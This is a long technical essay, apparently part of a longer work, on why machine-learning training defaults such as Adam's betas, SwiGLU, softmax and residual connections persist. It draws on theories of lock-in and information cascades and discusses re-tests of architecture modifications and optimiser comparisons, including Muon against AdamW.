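Comparing new projects with old ones helps distinguish this kind of lock-in from a good default. A team starting from nothing has no old weights or code to protect. If such teams choose the alternative while established ones keep the default, the work needed to switch is probably what keeps it in place. If both keep the default after a fair test, it is probably good.

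The effort of switching cannot explain why the betas persist. Changing them is a small configuration edit, as is changing the learning-rate schedule, yet several developers who dropped cosine decay in 2026 kept the betas at 0.9 and 0.95. Either these values are good enough, or developers have seen no evidence that would make them reconsider them.

### Information cascades

People can also converge on a bad option when sharing it brings no benefit. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains this through information cascades. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not their evidence, and at some point it becomes rational to copy them and ignore one's own evidence. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) credits Banerjee with a similar analysis, also in 1992.

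Suppose a new setting is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Developers decide one after another whether to adopt it, and each runs a private test that is correct with probability $p = 0.7$.

1. The first developer follows the test.
2. The second can work out the first's result from the choice. If the second test agrees with it, the second developer makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and the developer flips a coin.
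3. If both have adopted the setting, the third adopts it too, whatever the third test says. Even after a negative result, the probability that the setting is better is $(1+p)/3$, or 57%.
4. The fourth knows that the third's choice revealed nothing, and so is in the same position. Everyone after that copies as well.
5. If the first two choose differently, their results cancel out, and the third starts afresh.

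Now assume that the setting really is better. Two developers in a row can produce three outcomes:

$$P(\text{both adopt}) = p\left(p + \tfrac{1-p}{2}\right) = \tfrac{p(1+p)}{2} = 0.595,$$

$$P(\text{both reject}) = (1-p)\left(1-p+\tfrac{p}{2}\right) = \tfrac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2} = 0.195,$$

$$P(\text{they differ}) = p(1-p) = 0.21.$$

A difference only restarts the process, so the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is the second number as a share of the first two:

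$$P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{0.195}{0.595+0.195} = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} \approx 0.247.$$

The crowd chooses wrongly about 25% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of a developer who copies nobody. If 21 developers published their test results and followed the majority, they would choose wrongly less than 3% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. After ten developers, the chance that none has started is about 0.04%. A thousand adoptions may therefore contain no more evidence than the first two.

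A prominent first mover makes this worse. If the first developer's test is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, say 71% against 70%, the second developer already does best by copying, and so does everyone after. The crowd is then wrong 29% of the time. OpenAI in 2020 resembled such a leader. Many who copied GPT-3's betas probably ran no test of their own, in which case their adoption added no evidence.

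Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. Arthur's lock-in, by contrast, gets harder to reverse with every adopter. Lecture notes from Ohio State University explain how one public signal can break a cascade. In the example above, a developer whose private test is negative still adopts the setting, because the probability that it is good is 57%. One published negative result of the same accuracy lowers that probability to 36%. The developer then rejects the setting, and developers' choices start to carry information about their private tests again. In laboratory experiments, people also trust their own evidence more often than the theory predicts, so real cascades are probably less regular than the theory suggests.

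A published re-test is a way to tell the mechanisms apart, provided that developers find it credible at their own scale. A good default passes the re-test. If the result goes against the default, developers soon switch to the alternative in a cascade, but under lock-in they accept the result and keep the default because switching is as hard as before. Orvieto and Gower's re-test of the betas has not settled which mechanism keeps them in place, since a developer training a model a hundred times larger can reasonably doubt that the result applies.

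### When lock-in is an error

Economists disagree about how often lock-in does harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that proponents of the idea mix three different claims.

- First-degree path dependence means that early events decided the outcome, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the outcome turned out worse, but nobody could have known this at the time, or putting it right would cost more than it gains.
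- Third-degree path dependence means that a better outcome was available at a cost worth paying, and people still failed to reach it.

Liebowitz and Margolis use the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats as an example. If the formats were equally good, VHS won by accident and nothing was lost. If Beta later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee, buyers may regret the result but made no mistake. There is an error that someone could remedy only if buyers could have known that Beta was better, or could still switch at a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this often happens, because people who can see a better option have a reason to organise the move. In the case where B starts at 4 and gains 0.3 per adopter, a supplier who owned B could make up the difference for the first twenty buyers at a total cost of 63 units, then recover that through higher prices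 later.

Puffert replies that path dependence matters most where people lack foresight, and that a costly outcome deserves an explanation even if nobody can remedy it. He reports that David considered the third-degree category incoherent. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David also argues that critics misread what the theory implies for policy.

The three degrees are useful for judging training defaults, whichever side is right about markets. The choice of SwiGLU over GEGLU looks like the first degree, since Shazeer found no clear difference between them. BERT's masking rate is harder to classify. Its developers did not know of a better value, but they could have tested several rates on a smaller model. Liebowitz and Margolis give one definition of the third degree that could cover this case, which requires only a feasible way of "recognizing and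 achieving a preferred outcome". Their formal definition is narrower and requires that people knew of the better alternative when they chose. By the broader definition, an untested default is a remediable error whenever the improvement would have been worth more than the resources needed to test for it.

Their argument about incentives also depends on someone profiting from the improvement. No company owns AdamW or a value of $\beta_2$, so no supplier will subsidise an alternative. But a large developer chooses nearly all of its own recipe and keeps the savings from a cheaper training run, so it has a strong reason to look for better settings. That incentive does not apply to safety-relevant behaviour that the developer never measures. Developers are more likely to notice a default that wastes a tenth of the computing budget than one that makes refusals slightly easier to remove.

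The QWERTY keyboard is the most disputed case. As Puffert summarises David's account, the layout served partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and that machine soon went out of use. Schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners studied the layout that offices had. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never became widely used, although experiments seemed to favour it strongly.

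Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and the ergonomic studies they cite put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most, too little to justify the cost of retraining. The ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worth the cost, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of the typing schools. QWERTY may owe its dominance to history and still be sensible to keep. The weak part of David's case was the estimate of how much better the alternative was, and a claim that developers are stuck with a bad optimiser likewise needs evidence of how much better the alternative is.

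Britain's small coal wagons are stronger evidence of costly lock-in. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society. But mines and other private owners held many of the wagons, the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone, and regulation required the railways to compensate the owners. The small wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised the mines and the railways after the Second World War. Even this case may not be of the third degree, because Scott did not estimate the cost of the necessary legal changes.

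Divided control was the main obstacle there, and some training defaults are under more divided control than others. A single developer can change a weight decay value overnight, but replacing an operation that chips and software libraries are optimised for takes several companies.

### The hardware and software lotteries

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, named this last problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The term describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

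The main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks became widely accepted only decades later, partly because general-purpose processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, built for video games, did this well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another paper reported solving the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Software mattered as well. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

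Neural networks now benefit from the same effect. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for operations they expect to last, above all matrix multiplication. Hooker cites Barham and Isard's experience with capsule networks, an image-recognition design with unusual operations. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Capsule networks may not be a better design, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

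Some measurements exist for software. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) ran short tests of functions from three common machine-learning libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, on a graphics chip and on a TPU. The functions were the 20 most used in each library plus a random selection from the rest.

| Library | Functions that failed partly or fully on the graphics chip | Functions that failed partly or fully on the TPU |
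|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were no safer, and 46% of PyTorch's 20 most-used failed on the TPU. Mince and colleagues could time 43 PyTorch functions on both chips. All of them ran slower on the TPU, and 81.4% ran more than ten times slower. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 91.8% of functions ran faster on the TPU. Over 60% of the failures in TensorFlow and JAX happened because nobody had written the operation for that chip.

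The slowdowns would probably be smaller when training a large model. Mince and colleagues timed small, short tests, in which moving data and preparing the code take up much of the time. A training run spreads that overhead over weeks. The versions they tested also date from 2023 or earlier. The failures are better evidence of lock-in, because a missing operation stops a run of any length.

These lotteries affect architectures and optimisers much more than constants, because a different $\beta_2$ runs on the same code. To see whether hardware keeps an architecture in place, a developer can compare it with a rival twice, once with equal arithmetic and once with equal machine time. If the rival reaches a lower loss for the same arithmetic but a higher loss in the same time, the chips or the code are keeping the default in place. If the rival does worse in both comparisons, the chips and code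 are not the reason. A default that is better only on time is still the right choice for someone who has to train a model this year, but that advantage may disappear with the next generation of chips.

### Unification around the transformer

Researchers first used the transformer for translation, then for images, speech and protein structure. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) ask whether the field should welcome this spread. They agree that shared tools help researchers read papers from other areas and borrow their techniques. But they also argue that the field has become strongly path dependent, for two reasons.

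The first is that switching is hard. Developers of a different kind of model lack mature software, years of practical intuition, and an audience for early results. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe this as a trade-off between exploring new methods and exploiting a known one. Each time developers exploit the known method, it becomes easier to use again, so exploring looks worse by comparison. This is Arthur's bonus per adopter, but it comes from skills and software instead of sales.

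The second reason is that the path was partly arbitrary. They cite a study of image recognition in which older convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, became competitive with transformers once researchers gave them the same engineering improvements. They also cite a review of metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are. The review found very little progress over a decade once it accounted for growing computing power, because researchers had used more computing power to tune their new methods than to tune the old baselines.

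In both examples, claimed progress shrank under fairer comparison, but neither example concerns language. They make it plausible, but do not establish, that the transformer's lead in language also owes something to accumulated engineering. If convolutional networks only equal transformers on images, the choice between them is path dependence of the first degree, and developers have no reason to switch, because switching takes work and does not improve accuracy.

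Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to know whether the transformer is better than the alternatives is to put similar time and energy into them. As a partial test that takes less work, researchers can transfer the transformer's improvements to a rival one at a time (the data preparation, the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule) and record the performance gap after each. A steadily shrinking gap would suggest that the transformer's lead comes from accumulated engineering, while a gap that stays the same size after all the transfers, and at several model sizes, would suggest that the architecture itself is better.

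### Orabona's conjecture

Selection can also make two defaults support each other. In December 2020, the optimisation researcher Francesco Orabona published the blog post *Neural Networks (Maybe) Evolved to Make ADAM the Best Optimizer*. In the slides *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale-Freeness, and Relaxed Smoothness*, Orabona restates the conjecture that Adam may be the best optimiser because "we only keep using neural network architectures where Adam works".

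A default can persist without anyone using bad judgement. A researcher invents an architecture and trains it with Adam, because everyone does. If it trains badly, the researcher drops it and publishes nothing. After some years, the surviving architectures are the ones that suit Adam, so comparing optimisers on them favours Adam. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, similarly argue that the success of deep learning in general is a product of cultural evolution across many algorithms, and that the traits of one recent algorithm cannot explain it.

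Ordinary benchmarks cannot test the conjecture, because they compare optimizers on standard transformers, which are what the selection would have produced. Orvieto and Gower, for example, also tuned simpler methods on their 160-million-parameter models and found that these closed most of the gap between plain gradient descent and Adam but still did worse than Adam. That result is good evidence only about standard transformers.

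Orabona's own research offers a competing explanation. Unlike Adam, plain gradient descent does not cancel the scale of each weight's gradients, and it works poorly when gradients differ greatly in size between weights. Such differences are common in deep networks, so Adam could have an advantage without any selection. The slides also cite work that supports the conjecture's premise. In that work, batch normalisation, an architectural feature that keeps the values inside a network at similar scales, removed AdamW's advantage over Adam with the older form of weight decay. The architecture can therefore determine whether a choice of optimiser matters. The blog post *Backbone-Optimizer Coupling Bias* likewise treats the two as a pair and discusses whether the usual pairings are arbitrary.

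A direct test would use architectures that were not selected for working well with Adam. Researchers could generate a few hundred designs at random, or recover abandoned ones, and train each with Adam and several rivals, tuning every optimiser equally. If Adam leads by as much on these designs as on the standard transformer, selection is not the explanation. If its lead mostly disappears, the conjecture gains support, and every architecture that someone rejected after a single run with Adam becomes worth retesting. If a rival beats Adam on standard transformers, as the developers who have moved to Muon evidently expect, it would be winning on architectures that favour Adam if the conjecture is right.

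## Re-testing an architecture choice against run-to-run noise

Architecture choices are hard to re-test convincingly because many reported gains are not much larger than the difference in score between two runs of the same recipe. Changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial weights, slightly changes the final score. Researchers therefore have to measure this run-to-run noise before they can attribute a gain to a change in architecture.

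### The 2021 re-test

Narang and colleagues at Google ran the first large re-test of this kind in 2021, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt over 40 published modifications in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, usually keeping the parameter count or amount of computation similar. To estimate the noise, they trained every variant five times, each time for an eighth of the full training length. The baseline reached a loss of 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005. SwiGLU reached 2.127, which is 11 standard deviations lower, while plain GELU reached 2.179, which is within the noise.

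Most of the modifications brought no meaningful gain. Most of those that helped were small changes, such as a new activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. Errors in reimplementing the modifications are probably not the main reason for the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements depend on details of the original implementation.

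### The 2026 re-test

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They compared 20 configurations, a Llama-style baseline and 19 modifications, at 1.2 billion parameters. Every configuration used the common recipe, the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, and almost exactly the same amount of computation. They scored each one by its average accuracy on 12 tasks, including school science questions, reading comprehension and LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. One run took about 16 hours on eight AI chips.

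Several of the modifications alter softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. Others alter the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to its input. The table gives the baseline and 11 of the 19 modifications.

| Configuration | What it changes | Average accuracy | z | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets softmax weights below the uniform share to zero | 0.4922 | +4.47 | yes |
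| HybridNorm | normalises after the feed-forward block instead of before it | 0.4896 | +3.19 | yes |
| QK-Norm | normalises vectors before attention compares them | 0.4882 | +2.51 | no |
| Squared ReLU | replaces SwiGLU with a block that has no gate | 0.4878 | +2.36 | no |
| GeGLU | replaces the activation function in SwiGLU's gate | 0.4834 | +0.20 | no |
| Baseline | | 0.4829 | 0 | |
| DenseFormer | mixes earlier layers' outputs with fixed learned weights | 0.4809 | −0.97 | no |
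| LayerScale | multiplies each layer's output by a small learned factor | 0.4738 | −4.42 | yes |
| Hyper-Connections | carries several parallel residual streams | 0.4626 | −9.79 | yes |
| AttnRes | lets each layer choose among earlier layers' outputs by attention | 0.4218 | −29.47 | yes |
| SSMax | scales attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length | 0.4208 | −29.94 | yes |
| Sigmoid attention | replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token | 0.3217 | −77.68 | yes |

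### From a score to a verdict

The z column comes from three runs of the baseline with different seeds, which scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853. Their mean is 0.4829 and their standard deviation 0.00208, about a fifth of a percentage point. For QK-Norm,

$$z = \frac{0.4882 - 0.4829}{0.00208} \approx 2.5.$$

If QK-Norm had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. That would be good evidence from a single planned test. But with 19 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which lowers the limit to $0.05/19 = 0.26\%$ and requires a z of about 3.0. QK-Norm's 1.2% is above that limit. The correction reduces the number of modifications that look better than the baseline from six to two,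 and the number that look worse from six to five.

A modification that fails this test may still help. If its true gain were half a percentage point, a single run would pass the corrected threshold only about a quarter of the time. QK-Norm is probably such a case. Zhao and colleagues ran it with two more seeds, and the three runs together beat the three baseline runs with an uncorrected p-value of 0.015.

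The noise estimate is also less certain than the z-values suggest, because it comes from only three runs. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 0.001 to 0.013. Student's t-test accounts for this uncertainty. If one uses it to compare a single run with the three baseline runs, with the same correction, only the three largest failures remain significant. The seeds may not capture all the noise either. Zhao and colleagues write in the main text that each seed also changes the order of the data, but they write in an appendix that the order stayed fixed.

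The evidence for Softpick is stronger than its z-value alone indicates, because Zhao and colleagues repeated the run. The first run scored 0.4922, and two more seeds scored 0.4905 and 0.4931. If the first score had been lucky, the later ones would probably have been lower, but the average barely changed. All three runs also beat the best baseline run. HybridNorm has no repeat runs at this size.

### Three billion parameters

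Zhao and colleagues then tried 13 of the configurations at three billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged (its training broke down) between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds tried, so only one of the two significant gains held at the larger size. SSMax and Hyper-Connections also diverged.

Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. QK-Norm alone gained 1.4 points. The best was a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU, which had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion parameters. All seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so they are not independent confirmations. If that run scored low by chance, every gain looks too large.

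### When loss and accuracy disagree

Sigmoid attention's validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but its average accuracy fell 16 points to 32%, roughly what guessing would achieve on these tasks. SSMax lost 6 points of accuracy, although its loss rose by only 3.0%. AttnRes lost about as much accuracy as SSMax, but its loss rose by 13%, enough to suggest a drop in accuracy.

Loss can hide such failures because it averages over all the tokens in ordinary text, most of which can be predicted from nearby words. A task may depend on the few tokens that require the model to find a particular word much earlier in the passage. Zhao and colleagues report that with sigmoid attention, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42% to almost zero. They suggest that the model could not concentrate on a single token without softmax.

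The 2021 re-test contains a similar case. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between layers, had the same loss as the baseline after an eighth of the training and finished with a loss about 2% higher, but it scored 17 points lower on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE. Across all the variants, though, rankings by loss and by SuperGLUE score agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87. Loss is a reasonable first filter, but a developer should not accept a change to attention on loss alone.

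Run-to-run noise can also hide small gains in loss. Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different brand of chip. The two losses differed by 0.015, more than the improvement from either QK-Norm or Softpick, while average accuracy differed by only 0.01 points. Accuracy on individual tasks differed by up to 2.9 points, so a change on one task is weak evidence of a real improvement.

The sigmoid result is weaker evidence against sigmoid attention than it looks. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), Ramapuram and colleagues subtract $\log n$ from each attention score, where $n$ is the length of the text. The weights then add up to about one at the start of training, and a single weight can still grow to nearly one. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) uses the same adjustment and credits it with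 stable training and results that match softmax. Zhao and colleagues instead started the adjustment at zero and divided every weight by $n$. With $n = 1{,}024$, no token can receive a weight above 0.001 unless other parts of the network learn to compensate.

The varying length of the test questions may have caused a further problem. Sigmoid attention and SSMax, the two methods whose accuracy fell much further than their loss implied, both have the text length $n$ in their formula. The training and validation texts always came in blocks of 1,024 tokens. If the code used the actual length of each test question, it scaled attention in a way these models had never been trained with. The paper doesn't examine this possibility, and measuring the loss on short texts would settle it. The paper's account of which tasks failed also needs checking. Zhao and colleagues report that sigmoid attention lost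 3 to 8 points of accuracy on each of the other 11 tasks, which together with LAMBADA explains at most 11 of the 16 points.

### The advantage of the incumbent

Every variant in the 2026 re-test used settings that earlier developers had chosen for ordinary transformers. Write $L(a, r)$ for the loss of architecture $a$ with recipe $r$, $r_0$ for the incumbent's recipe and $r_1$ for the best recipe for the new design. The measured difference then has two parts:

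$$L(\text{new}, r_0) - L(\text{old}, r_0) = \underbrace{\big[L(\text{new}, r_1) - L(\text{old}, r_0)\big]}_{\text{each with its own recipe}} + \underbrace{\big[L(\text{new}, r_0) - L(\text{new}, r_1)\big]}_{\text{cost of the borrowed recipe}}.$$

The second part is never negative. If the recipe is the best one for the incumbent, the test understates gains and overstates losses. A new design that wins anyway has strong support, but one that loses may be worse or may just need different settings. The recipe may not be the best for the incumbent, since Zhao and colleagues did not tune it for their baseline. A modification could then win because it trains better at a badly chosen learning rate.

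Both teams deliberately kept the settings fixed across variants. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each variant separately would give an advantage to the one tuned most, bringing back the confusion they wanted to remove. Narang and colleagues add that a useful improvement should work without special settings, and that if settings were the problem, at least a few variants would have happened to suit the ones used. Their second argument is weak because the baseline's settings suited it through years of development, not luck.

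Narang and colleagues measured the effect of tuning only on the Universal Transformer, a design that applies the same layer repeatedly. With the standard settings, its loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, two improved on this result, and the better one reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. Both also cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes most of what makes the design different.

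Some of the 2026 failures seem to come from a poor fit with the shared recipe. LayerScale multiplies each layer's output by a factor that starts at 0.0001, and its inventors adjusted their other settings to suit this. Under the shared recipe, its layers may have learned too slowly. HybridNorm broke down shortly after the learning rate reached its peak, so a lower peak or a longer warm-up might have saved it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retuning could make the diverging methods stable, and claim only that they fail under the shared recipe.

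### Altered residual connections at DeepSeek and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers have reported gains from the kinds of residual connection that did badly in the 2026 re-test. The standard connection computes $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$, where $h_l$ is the input to layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes. Every earlier layer therefore contributes to the sum with the same weight of one. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi team at Moonshot replaced this sum with a weighted average,

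$$h_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the output of an earlier layer and the weights $\alpha_{i\to l}$ come from a softmax, so they can differ from token to token. This is the AttnRes of the table above.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version of Hyper-Connections. The original method keeps several copies of the residual stream and mixes them at every layer with a learned matrix. These matrices multiply across layers, and in a 27-billion-parameter model they amplified signals up to 3,000 times. The training loss jumped around step 12,000. DeepSeek requires each matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that sum to one, so that mixing cannot enlarge the signal overall. In practice, the largest amplification fell to about 1.6 times. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with the ordinary residual connection, accuracy was higher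 on all eight benchmarks, and training took 6.7% longer.

| Change | Zhao and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | *Attention Residuals*, 436 million active parameters | Xie and colleagues, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFormer | accuracy 0.2 points lower, within noise | loss 0.001 higher | not tested |
| Hyper-Connections | simplified version: accuracy 2.0 points lower | DeepSeek's type: loss 0.019 lower | DeepSeek's type: loss 0.021 lower |
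| AttnRes | accuracy 6.1 points lower, loss 0.33 higher | loss 0.029 lower | not tested |

Separate tuning does not explain the disagreement. Moonshot chose the settings for its smaller comparisons on the baseline, which it says "intentionally favors the baseline", and Xie and colleagues list one set of training settings for each model size. Scale alone does not explain it either, since Moonshot found gains at all five sizes it compared, from 194 to 528 million active parameters. Those were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, while the re-test used dense models, so size is not the only difference between them.

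The implementation is the most likely cause of the Hyper-Connections result. Zhao and colleagues left out the learned mixing between streams because their shared code could not support it. When Xie and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, that mixing accounted for 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027. The re-test therefore provides little evidence about the full method.

The AttnRes failure is harder to explain. Moonshot's paper states that the vectors that determine the weights must start at zero, so that every earlier layer counts equally at first. Zhao and colleagues started them at small random values but divided the scores by the square root of the model's width. The starting weights would then differ by only about 2%, which seems too little to raise the loss by 13%. The dense design, another part of the recipe or an undetected error could be responsible.

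Both companies were testing their own inventions, and neither reports repeated seeds. In Moonshot's largest comparison, between models with 48 billion parameters in total, AttnRes scored better on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other, but each model was trained only once. In Moonshot's smaller experiments, AttnRes had the lower loss in all 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement in loss. The best shape for AttnRes was also deeper and narrower than the best shape for the existing connection, so a comparison that uses only the latter can favour the existing connection.

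Moonshot also tested a variant of DeepSeek's method in its own code and found a gain. This is better evidence than DeepSeek's own result because Moonshot was promoting a rival method. Both companies have since put the new connections into large models. *DeepSeek-V4* uses DeepSeek's version, and Kimi lists AttnRes as one of two architectural changes in K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that another developer has adopted AttnRes and added a learned scale, which improved performance in that developer's experiments.

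### The verdict on three defaults

A shared-recipe re-test can show that an alternative works at the sizes tested when swapped in with no other changes. Alternatives that failed may have needed other settings or a more faithful implementation, so the re-test cannot show that the default is the best choice. The 2026 results change the case for some defaults more than for others.

SwiGLU has no clear advantage over its closest alternatives. GeGLU performed equally well, as in Shazeer's original experiment. Squared ReLU scored half a point higher at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.9 points higher at three billion, although neither result is conclusive. A developer with a reason to prefer either one, such as speed on particular chips, risks little by switching at these sizes.

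Softpick is now a credible alternative to softmax. It gained about 0.9 points at both sizes under a recipe nobody had tuned for it. But the texts were only 1,024 tokens long, and all the results come from one codebase. Narang and colleagues recommend testing a modification in several unrelated codebases, and Softpick should pass that test before it replaces softmax.

The standard residual connection is no longer the best-supported choice for large mixture-of-experts models, where two developers have measured gains from replacing it. Whether replacing it helps a dense model of one to three billion parameters is still unclear, because the re-test used a reduced form of one alternative and got an unexplained result for the other. A useful next experiment would train the standard connection and the full versions of both alternatives at 1.2 billion parameters, with three or four learning rates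 for each connection and three seeds at its best rate.

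## Re-testing an optimiser with equal tuning on both sides

A developer can test a new activation function without changing the rest of the recipe, but a new optimiser needs its own settings because the same learning rate produces steps of different sizes in different optimisers. How optimisers rank therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer tuned each one. The most important current comparison is between AdamW and Muon, and some developers have already switched to Muon.

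### Muon's update next to AdamW's

AdamW rescales the update of each weight separately, whereas Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) works on each weight matrix as a whole. For an $m \times n$ hidden-layer matrix $W$, each step goes as follows.

1. Muon averages the gradients $G_t$ over recent steps, $M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)G_t$. It keeps no average of squared gradients, so it stores one extra number per weight where AdamW stores two.
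2. Any matrix can be written as $M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the update pushes along each direction. Muon aims to drop $\Sigma$ and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes the result as keeping only the directions, $UV^\top$.
3. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result. It divides $M_t$ by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get $X_0$, then repeats this calculation five times:

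$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k,$$

with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$.

4. It rescales the result $O_t$ and updates the weights, with the same kind of weight decay as AdamW:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\lambda W_{t-1} - \eta\,\rho\sqrt{\max(m,n)}\;O_t.$$

The third step changes each singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$ and leaves the directions alone. Small values more than triple at each pass until they approach 1, while large ones shrink. A value that starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.77, and one that starts at 0.01 ends at about 0.70, so a 50-fold difference almost disappears. The values never settle at exactly 1 because, as Jordan (2024) explains in a code comment, the coefficients are chosen to raise small values in as few passes as possible.

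The square root in the last step corrects for the shape of the matrix. The entries of $UV^\top$ have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, so without the correction larger matrices would get smaller changes per weight. The constant $\rho$, usually 0.2, then brings the typical change close to AdamW's. *MeqMuon* (2026) credits both this scaling and the weight decay to a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues; the original Muon had neither. According to PyTorch, which offers the scaling as an option, Muon can then reuse a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. This is convenient, but it means Muon runs with settings that were chosen for AdamW.

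Models trained with Muon, such as DeepSeek-V4, still use AdamW for everything outside the hidden-layer matrices. Muon also does more arithmetic than AdamW, about 15 matrix multiplications per weight matrix at every step. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz* (2026), Muon reaches the same loss in fewer steps, but each step takes longer.

### Search ranges and the untuned epsilon

Years before Muon, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, showed how easily a tuning procedure can decide the winner. Their argument starts from the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, then

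$$\gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}\,\hat m_t,$$

which is gradient descent with momentum, an older method that follows the average gradient without rescaling it. Adam therefore contains momentum as a special case, and with enough tuning it cannot do worse. A comparison in which Adam loses to momentum has left out the settings that would have let it draw level.

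A well-known comparison by Wilson and colleagues found that adaptive optimisers such as Adam generalised worse than stochastic gradient descent. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they ran its code on an image-classification task and tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. Across four tasks the best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude, yet most papers left it at $10^{-8}$. Choi and colleagues conclude that Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ should count as different optimisers.

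Some differences between optimisers remained after more tuning. On a small transformer language model, tuned Adam reached the target loss in 60% of the steps that tuned momentum needed.

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested how much tuning helps in ordinary use. They ran 15 optimisers on eight small problems with four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets: the inventors' default settings, or a random search of 25, 50 or 75 runs. They then repeated the best setting with ten seeds, for a total of 53,760 runs. No optimiser was best in every test. Trying several optimisers with default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one, and Adam remained a good choice.

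That result supported Adam as a default in 2020, but it provides little evidence about language models. None of the problems used a transformer, and the only language task was predicting the next character of *War and Peace* with an older kind of network. Schmidt and colleagues also kept Adam's $\epsilon$ fixed, so by Choi and colleagues' definition they tested a restricted version of Adam.

### AdamW against ten alternatives

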